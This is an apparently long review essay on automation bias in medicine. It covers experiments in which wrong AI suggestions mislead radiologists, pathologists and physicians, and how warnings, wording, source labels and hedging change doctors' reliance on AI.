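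The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said the team had expected wrong suggestions to mislead novices but was surprised by the effect on experts. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would mean more unnecessary tests. On the researchers' measure of this bias, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 and the very experienced group scored 1.2.

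The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have done alone. The gap of 60 percentage points in the inexperienced group combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. This matters because readers can often disagree with experts even without AI. In a later study by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) working without AI chose exactly the same BI-RADS category as a panel of experts in only 46.6 percent of readings.

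If the inexperienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study would also have scored about 47 percent alone, correct suggestions raised their score by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. They scored about 62 percent across all 40 mammograms, so the AI would have helped overall. If they would have scored 75 percent alone, the AI would have lowered their overall score by 13 points. The 47 percent figure is only an illustration because the two studies used different mammograms and readers, but the published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

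The fictitious AI was right on 28 of 40 mammograms, or 70 percent. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have outscored the moderately experienced group, which scored about 64 percent, and the inexperienced group. The very experienced group scored about 71 percent. The less experienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Because right suggestions were more common, they lost more correct answers by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

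The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Someone who initially considers every level of accuracy equally likely, then sees a system get ten out of ten right, should expect it to be right about 92 percent of the time (11/12). Collins's objection to the student-performance experiments applies here too, since some of the trust that Dratsch and colleagues measured was a sensible response to misleading evidence. That does not explain all of the trust, because the radiologists could also see the mammogram.

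It is hard to say how the results would change at a realistic error rate. Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, radiologists had many chances to notice that the AI could fail. In a clinic where errors are rarer, they might check less and miss a larger share of them. But a real AI is usually more reliable than this one, so following it would do less harm overall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

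The same review describes trials in which AI support helped. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. MASAI measured the results of the whole screening process, which doesn't rule out that radiologists followed some wrong suggestions. Any harm from this was smaller than the benefit, at least in the number of cancers found.

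Wrong suggestions can also cause omission errors, in which doctors overlook something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that the radiologists missed some cancers because they had not examined the area closely enough to form their own opinion and weigh it against the AI's.

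### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks of a commercial AI program and once without. The mammography experiment lacked this comparison. On half of the scans, the program had made at least one real mistake by marking a normal vessel, such as a loop in an artery.

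The researchers showed the readers five correct examples first, partly to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Of 30 spots that the AI marked falsely, the three least experienced readers, who had at most a year in neuroradiology, rated 19 as certainly normal without the marks but only 7 with them. The number of spots for which they recommended a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21.

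Three board-certified radiologists with more experience went from 18 certain ratings to 14, a change that could be due to chance. Three neuroradiologists gave 19 both times. The study had too few readers to rule out a modest effect on specialists, but it shows that an AI's mistakes can affect readers very differently.

The inexperienced readers also benefited the most. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81 to 66 percent, though not statistically significantly. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88 to 97 percent and specificity stayed at 79 percent. The average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

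The novices found more aneurysms but also raised more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues say that about 2 percent of people have one. Suppose a program marks 95 percent of scans with an aneurysm and 5 percent of those without. Out of 1,000 scans, it will correctly mark 19 and wrongly mark 49. Although the program is right on 95 percent of scans, only 28 percent of its marks are correct, so a reader who knows only the first figure would trust each mark far too much.

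### Pathologists and time pressure

The earlier example of negative consultations came from a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The 28 participants, most of them pathologists with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimates. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, a countdown limited participants to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

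| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the person's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Over all the images, the regression method described earlier gave weights of 0.55 for the person's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as moderate anchoring.

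The AI reduced the average error, even though negative consultations outnumbered positive ones, 38 to 29. Both results are possible because those totals include only consultations in which the estimate crossed 25 percent. A common DNA test requires samples with at least that percentage of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates a sample that contains too few, the test may miss a mutation, and doctors may choose treatment based on a false negative.

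Participants crossed the line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. The rate of negative consultations was about 7 percent, within the 6 to 11 percent range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from a 2012 review of other medical fields. The review's figures come from older decision aids, so the rate has not obviously risen with newer AI.

The regression probably overstates how much the AI influenced people. Suppose the true percentage is 60, a pathologist first estimates 45, and the AI estimates 58. Two weeks later, the pathologist looks again, ignores the AI and says 55. The regression counts this as a move towards the AI, although the pathologist only took a better look. Nobody in the experiment made a second estimate without AI, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

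The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists may have recognised some of the bad advice, but in the "good advice" cases the first estimate was by definition relatively poor, so a second look would often have moved it in the AI's direction anyway. The 0.30 is more worrying, because in those cases pathologists moved towards an estimate worse than their own.

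Time pressure increased the weight people gave the AI's advice but not the number of negative consultations. Some of the increase in weight may again come from less reliable first estimates. If the increase is real, it may also be sensible, since hurried estimates are less accurate and the formula then gives a higher best weight for the advice. The countdown raised the average error by 1.7 points when people worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had AI, so the AI appears to have offset some of the harm from haste.

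The danger is in cases where the AI is wrong. Negative consultations under time pressure ended further from the truth than those without it, although this comparison rests on 19 cases in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory. Pathologists at work can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on an easy one, so their workload might affect their reliance on AI differently.

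### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

The image studies gave doctors a category, a mark or a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested written diagnostic advice. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients.

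All of the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference materials. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Akhtar and colleagues' registration for the trial, specifies that participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the evidence for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and the group whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval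 from 8.3 to 19.7. Participants chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages cover all six patients, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients whose recommendations had no errors, it scored about 62 percent on the other three, a loss of 23 points. If the physicians who ignored ChatGPT lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 33 points.

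The training did not prevent the problem. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Part of the difference between the two groups could also be help that only the first group received. A third group diagnosing the same patients without ChatGPT could have separated this help from harm, but the trial did not include one.

Good advice does not always help much either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access gained little of the possible improvement, while Qazi and colleagues' participants scored lower because of wrong advice. Both can happen if doctors do not reliably tell good advice from bad. It may also matter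 whether doctors have to question a chatbot or receive a finished recommendation.

### Is the problem AI, or wrong information?

In a 2026 reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis. If so, the trial shows that physicians use the information they receive, but not that they have a bias specific to automated systems.

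The objection is correct about what the trial measured. Both groups received advice from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether that advice contained errors. To test for a bias towards automation, a trial would need to keep the advice the same and change its source.

*Do as AI say* reports an experiment of this kind on chest X-rays. Physicians received identical advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Radiologists were about 40 percent more accurate when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and physicians from other specialties were about 38 percent more accurate. The stated source made no statistically significant difference in either group. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, because wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians were told it came from a human as when they were told it came from an AI.

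The radiologists also rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their accuracy just as much. Asking doctors whether they trust an AI may therefore reveal little about how much its suggestions affect them.

A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, had a different result. All of the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when the researchers attributed it to an AI. The paper suggests that seeing errors may matter, because people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's. Participants in the first experiment saw some wrong advice, which might have cancelled an initial preference for AI. The two experiments also had different participants, which could also explain the different results.

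To settle the dispute, researchers could give physicians the same patients and the same written recommendations, some right and some wrong, and vary whether they attribute them to ChatGPT, a senior colleague or a medical reference work. They would need to tell all the physicians how accurate the advice really was, giving the same figure for each source. Another group would work without advice. If the wrong recommendations did equal harm whichever source was named, Zwaan and colleagues would be right that the result can be explained without automation. If they did more harm when attributed to ChatGPT, the extra harm would be evidence of automation bias.

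Comparison with a group that received no advice would show how much wrong recommendations worsen doctors' judgements and how much right ones improve them. Knowing how accurate the advice was would let readers judge whether doctors gave it too much weight, whatever its source.

Such a trial would have to be large. *Trust or Verify?* planned for 50 physicians, enough to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. A comparable design would need about four times as many to detect an 8-point difference between the loss under ChatGPT's name and the loss under a colleague's. A label on a page also may not reproduce what happens when doctors choose to consult a chatbot themselves.

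Even if a suggestion sways a doctor's decision equally whether it comes from a colleague or from software, the source can affect the total harm. A doctor may ask a colleague about a few difficult patients but have software that comments on every scan. A program can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas colleagues at different hospitals make different mistakes. A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge to make physicians check more selectively. Such a nudge could be useful whether or not the bias is specific to AI.

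### Residents reading breast images

Two studies from 2026 looked at radiologists in training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written reports on 15 fictitious patients. Each report included an AI's estimate of cancer risk and an interpretation. The cases came in two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and the two estimates differed by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, so the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions on the same patients.

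Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening, in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was suitable and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, the figures were 92 and 48 percent. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7 and 89.3 percent.

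The early-stage residents had some doubt about the AI's wrong estimates, but evidently not enough to override them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was suitable and 3 when it was wrong. The advanced residents distinguished between the two much more sharply, with medians of 5 and 1.

When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents had chosen the right BI-RADS group, they still switched to the AI's mistaken plan for what to do next in 19.4 percent of cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents handed part of the responsibility for the decision to the AI. A resident might also have reasoned that a high risk estimate justified a biopsy even when the images looked benign, since missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but this would not explain switching when the AI's estimate was too low.

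The participants read reports and saw no images. A wrong estimate led to worse decisions than a suitable one, but the study had no condition without AI, so it doesn't show how the early-stage residents would have done alone.

Cîrlig and colleagues studied smaller influences with a real AI program. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they reviewed their own answers with the program's output. The AI thus served as a second opinion, and this order tends to protect a person's first judgement.

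The residents changed their BI-RADS category in only 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7 percent. Of those changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' verdict and 80 moved further away. Exact agreement with the experts barely rose, from 46.6 to 47.6 percent. The more practical gain was at category 4, where doctors start to consider a biopsy. When the experts had chosen category 4 or 5, the residents also chose one of those categories in 72.0 percent of readings without AI and 82.3 percent with it, and they did not put more of the other readings in those categories.

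Residents usually changed their category in the direction the program suggested. When it reported high suspicion, they raised their category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. When it found nothing, they lowered it 67 times and raised it 12 times. The reports of high suspicion probably drew residents' attention to something on the image. When the program found nothing, it had nothing to point to, so residents who then lowered their category had to rely on its judgement or find their own reason on a second look.

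Residents' confidence changed more than their diagnoses did. It rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 increased from 70 to 81 percent. In 325 readings, residents changed their confidence but not their chosen category. They attributed 83 percent of these changes to trust in the AI and only 5.5 percent to the AI showing them something they had missed.

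The residents became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Agreement with a good program can justify confidence, but a resident who feels sure is less likely to ask a senior colleague for help. Cîrlig and colleagues note that no group reviewed its answers a second time without AI, so some of the increase could also have come from seeing the same images again.

### What experience protects against

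In all of these studies that compared levels of experience, the least experienced doctors were more easily misled than the most experienced. But years of practice alone do not explain the differences. The advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study lost only about one percentage point when the AI was wrong, while the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, lost 37.

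The kind of mistake the AI makes probably matters. The residents saw risk estimates that clearly contradicted a written description, and the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study could inspect a marked vessel and recognise a normal loop. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had to choose one category on a scale where even trained readers disagree. A radiologist may easily reject a 5 for a healthy breast but have no firm reason to prefer a 2 over a suggested 3. Experience should help most when the image contains evidence that the AI is wrong and the doctor has learned to recognise it.

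This would also explain why specific experience can matter more than general training. The board-certified radiologists in the aneurysm study had five to six and a half years in radiology but at most three in neuroradiology, and their results fell between those of the novices and the specialists. Medical students have little general training or specific experience. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students gained most from a chatbot where they were weakest, but they did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

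Experienced doctors also rely less on AI in general. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each step up through four levels of experience. This does not necessarily mean that experienced doctors are less biased, because a more accurate person should give the same advice less weight. Experts and novices could therefore differ in reliance even if both weighed the AI's advice perfectly. To find out whether experience reduces bias, researchers would have to compare each group's reliance with the best level for that group.

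Relying less on AI can worsen doctors' judgements when its suggestions are accurate. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate suggestions, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with their existing impression. These doctors would look ideal in an experiment that tested only wrong suggestions on easy cases.

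A doctor can be confident and still be influenced by the AI. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The second result may be partly because agreeing with the AI reassured them. A supervisor who sees only the doctor's final answer and level of confidence cannot tell whether that confidence came from examining the tissue or from the AI's suggestion.

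Doctors sometimes follow an AI for reasons unrelated to diagnostic skill. In the aneurysm study, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's marks because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of a mark, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify disagreeing. More experienced radiologists can do this more easily, but they will still be blamed if the mark turns out to be right.

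## How the wording and framing of a suggestion change its influence

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program usually cannot change the program's answers, but it can change how they are presented. It might describe the program as 80 percent accurate or warn staff that it makes mistakes, and it might phrase each answer as an instruction or as an observation. New wording costs far less than a better program, but it helps only if it changes how people respond to the same answer.

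### Accuracy or error rate

People rate a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it has a 50 percent success rate rather than a 50 percent failure rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether descriptions of an AI have a similar effect.

The researchers asked 175 university students to act as clinicians and diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Some students learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others learned the reverse. Sixty pictures had a label with a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made this diagnosis wrong on all ten pictures with 40 percent dark cells and right on the other 50, so students could catch every mistake by looking at the colours.

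Before starting, one group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third saw no figure. (The true error rate was 16.7 percent.)

| What students read | Number of students | Errors on pictures where the AI was wrong | AI error rate students estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 35% |
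| No figure | 59 | 29% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors protects people better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the direct comparison between the two wordings was far from statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that saw no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. When the analysis also accounted for which colour meant disease, the overall difference between the three groups fell just short of significance. Judging by the spread of the results, reliably testing for a gap of seven percentage points would require roughly 300 people per group.

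The students who saw no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet they followed its mistakes most often. Knowing roughly how often an AI fails therefore does not seem to be enough to stop people from following its mistakes. The messages may have worked by prompting students to look at the cells more carefully.

Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song compared similar wordings in an experiment with 120 participants, who had an AI's help in choosing items for surviving in a desert. As Vicente and Matute describe the results, people who saw either "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate" trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who saw no figure. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings.

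The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since neither found a significant difference between the positive and negative wording. One likely reason is that readers can already infer from "80% correct" that the AI is sometimes wrong. The tasks may also matter, because a student who becomes suspicious of a diagnosis can check the colours, while someone choosing between survival items has little evidence to check. Vicente and Matute add that their medical setting involved higher stakes. The wording could still have an effect, because a 2005 experiment found that the same two descriptions changed how people used an automated aid to find a letter on a screen.

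### General warnings

Vicente and Matute's other two experiments tested a warning that contained no numbers. All participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Some also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but saw no suggestions. The AI was now wrong on every picture with 60 percent dark cells.

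| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong, experiment 2 (198 people) | Errors where the AI was wrong, experiment 3 (243 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 30% | 35% |
| AI and warning | 17% | 32% |
| Warning, no AI | not tested | 4% |

The same warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, where warned participants made eight times as many errors as those working alone. Participants in the third experiment were also told when the AI was on or off, which may have affected them, but the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance. Across both experiments, the error rate averaged about 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it.

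In the third experiment, people working alone misjudged 13 percent of the pictures with 40 percent dark cells, while people who saw the AI's correct suggestions misjudged 3 to 5 percent. Across all 60 pictures, however, people misjudged about 3 percent without the AI and 6 percent with it, whether or not they had read the warning. After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group still misjudged 15 percent of the affected pictures and the unwarned group 24 percent, a difference that was again not significant.

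Vicente and Matute also varied whether the AI missed the disease or reported it when it was absent, and found no reliable difference between the two. Their participants were not doctors, and nobody told them how serious each error would be.

Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Their own experiments were unlikely to detect this problem, because participants could see that the correct suggestions were correct. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems often attach the same standard disclaimer to many kinds of answers. A disclaimer repeated this often may be less noticeable than Vicente and Matute's warning, which participants read once, shortly before the task.

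### Instructions and descriptions

Rephrasing the suggestion itself may have a larger effect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

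One group worked without AI. The others saw the output of one of two versions of a language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while the other suggested it equally often for every group. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a description, in which the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

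People working without AI showed no significant bias. When clinicians saw the biased model's instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. None of these differences was significant among people who saw the same model's output as flags.

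The next table shows how closely participants followed the AI. Each number is the odds of calling the police when the model's output pointed towards doing so, divided by the odds when it did not, so 1 means no influence. If clinicians called the police in 30 percent of cases without such output, a ratio of 2.82 would mean they called in about 55 percent of cases with it.

| Participants and model | Instruction | Flag |
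|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

The two formats differed in wording and in how often participants saw a message. Instructions always recommended either the police or medical help, whereas flags did not appear when the model would have recommended medical help. The ratios for instructions therefore combine the effect of recommending the police on some calls with the effect of recommending medical help on others. If both effects were equally strong, each would account for a ratio of about 1.7 among clinicians using the unbiased model, close to the 1.57 for flags. The second difference cannot explain the results for the biased model, whose flags had no measurable influence.

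Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and did not directly test the difference between instructions and flags. Their confidence intervals suggest that the difference in how closely people followed the biased model is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that flags reduced racial disparities among clinicians, for whom the ratio was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags.

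Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. The experiment measured whether participants treated groups equally, not whether they decided correctly, so it cannot show which format led to better decisions overall. If a model is more accurate than its users at assessing danger, a format that makes the model's suggestions easier to ignore could cause harm.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems can favour certain goals and values even though they leave people to decide what to do with the information. For example, flagging a call for violence draws attention to danger rather than the caller's medical needs.

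### Attitudes towards AI

Another approach is to change what people think of AI before they see any suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tried this in one of two pilot studies, which together included 92 radiologists. Before reading 15 mammograms, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while others watched no video. The suggestions, which the researchers had written, were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts.

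The videos made no significant difference to diagnostic errors. Across both studies, radiologists gave the correct category 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. The suggestions may not account for the whole gap, because the right and wrong suggestions appeared on different breasts.

The pilot is weak evidence that attitudes do not matter. Its 92 radiologists were split into seven groups across the two studies, about 13 per group. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also report average errors close to zero for radiologists with more and less experience of AI, which suggests that ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. If they compared the videos using the same error score, they could have missed a change in accuracy.

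A favourable introduction may also lose its effect once people see the AI make a major mistake. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports on University at Buffalo research in which describing an AI as competent made people more forgiving of small mistakes. After a major mistake, trust fell sharply however positively the researchers had described the AI.

### Naming the source

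People often rate advice lower when they believe it comes from an AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults saw health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The gap was similar between advice that matched common sense (3.46) and advice that went against it (3.12).

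Other studies of ratings found similar results. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice as less reliable when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Naming a human alongside the AI did not improve the ratings. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that the same AI advice received better ratings with an expert label than with no label.

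People can rate advice lower and still follow it just as much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), which surveys mixed findings on source labels, describes a study in which revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change people's intention to use the advice. The radiologists in *Do as AI say* showed a similar gap between their ratings and their decisions.

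In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument for it. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but some were attributed to an expert AI, some to a human policy expert and some to nobody.

Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference could be chance, since the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. Nearly 95 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people, however, responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

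van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for smaller effects by measuring response times. In each of two experiments, 46 people saw X-rays with advice such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The researchers attributed the human advice to other participants in the first experiment and to trained radiologists in the second.

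People took longer to respond when advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. The label did not affect how often people agreed with the advice in the first experiment. In the second, people agreed 92 percent of the time with correct advice that a bone was not fractured when the advice was labelled as coming from radiologists, and 88 percent of the time when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

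Van Maanen and colleagues explained these results with a model in which people gather evidence for each answer until it reaches a threshold. The threshold was slightly higher when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, which suggests people were more cautious. But people also needed less evidence to agree with the advice than to disagree, whatever the label. This preference was 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the label. Some preference for agreeing was reasonable because most of the advice was correct.

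### Confident and hedged wording

An AI can also give the same answer with more or less certainty, as in "this is a fracture" and "this may be a fracture". *U-Lens* (2026) reviews research in which such expressions affected people's trust, their agreement with the AI and their performance. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy.

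A reliable hedge gives readers information about which answers are more likely to be wrong, so its effect is not purely a framing effect. Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 cases and hedges on 20 of them. If ten of the hedged answers are wrong, the AI is right on 50 percent of the hedged answers and 94 percent of the others, so readers should check the hedged ones more carefully. If the AI hedges at random, both kinds of answer are right about 85 percent of the time, and the hedges don't help readers decide which answers to check.

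Expressing uncertainty can also increase agreement with an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it for the whole answer reduced people's confidence in their own final answers.

### Framing compared with the suggestion itself

In most of the experiments that allow a comparison, showing people a suggestion or argument had a much larger effect than changing its framing.

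| Experiment | Effect of the suggestion or argument | Effect of changing its framing |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | Errors rose from 4% to 35% where the AI was wrong | With a warning, errors were 32% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Support rose by 9.7 points | AI and human labels differed by about 1 point |
| Schroeder and colleagues, vaccine conversations | Workers chose 81–87% of GPT-4's labels, up from 40% | Formats differed by at most 6 percentage points |

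Advice to job seekers shows a similar pattern. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) compared three ways of wording the same recommendation: as direct advice, as what similar job seekers do, or as a way to avoid a common bias. The three wordings had very similar effects, and the content of the recommendation mattered much more than the wording.

Adam and colleagues' experiment is the main exception, since the biased model's instructions strongly influenced participants and its flags had no influence. Unlike the other changes in wording, replacing instructions with flags also told participants less about what to do. To find out how much of the effect came from phrasing, researchers could give every participant an explicit message on every call. One group would read "call the police" or "send medical help", and the other "high risk of violence" or "low risk of violence".

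## What remains after the suggestion is gone

Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings went on making some of the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. This matters for people who use an AI only some of the time, such as a radiologist who reads scans at two hospitals, only one of which has the software. When they work without the AI, they may return to their own standard or keep applying the one they absorbed from it.

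### Repeating an AI's errors without the AI

The test with dark and light cells comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). They first checked that participants could apply the rule, for example that mostly dark cells mean disease. In one experiment, 100 people then classified 60 pictures with an AI's labels, and 99 people classified the same pictures without the labels. The AI was again wrong only on the ten pictures with 40 percent dark cells. Both groups then classified 25 more pictures without the AI's labels.

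In another experiment, one group judged 40 pictures with the AI and then 40 alone, and the other group did the reverse. The table shows how often people misjudged the pictures in which 40 percent of the cells were dark.

| Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Alone in both phases (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| With AI, then alone (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
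| Alone, then with AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

Even after the AI was gone, people who had worked with it made several times as many errors as people who had not. Their errors fell by about half in the 60-picture experiment but hardly at all in the 40-picture experiment. Practising alone first did not protect people either, since their error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent once the AI's labels appeared.

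Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start examining the pictures carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. The AI did follow a consistent rule, treating any picture with at least 40 percent dark cells as mostly dark, as if the cut-off were between 30 and 40 percent instead of 50.

Someone who had learned that cut-off would also treat an evenly split picture as mostly dark. In the unassisted phase, the researchers included five such pictures, which could not be classified by the original rule. In the 60-picture experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified 58 percent of them in line with the AI's cut-off, compared with 43 percent for people who had always worked alone. In the other experiment, the figures were 74 percent for people who had already worked with the AI and 53 percent for those who had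 not yet seen it. Careless people would guess at random on these pictures, so the lean towards one answer suggests that at least some participants had learned the AI's rule.

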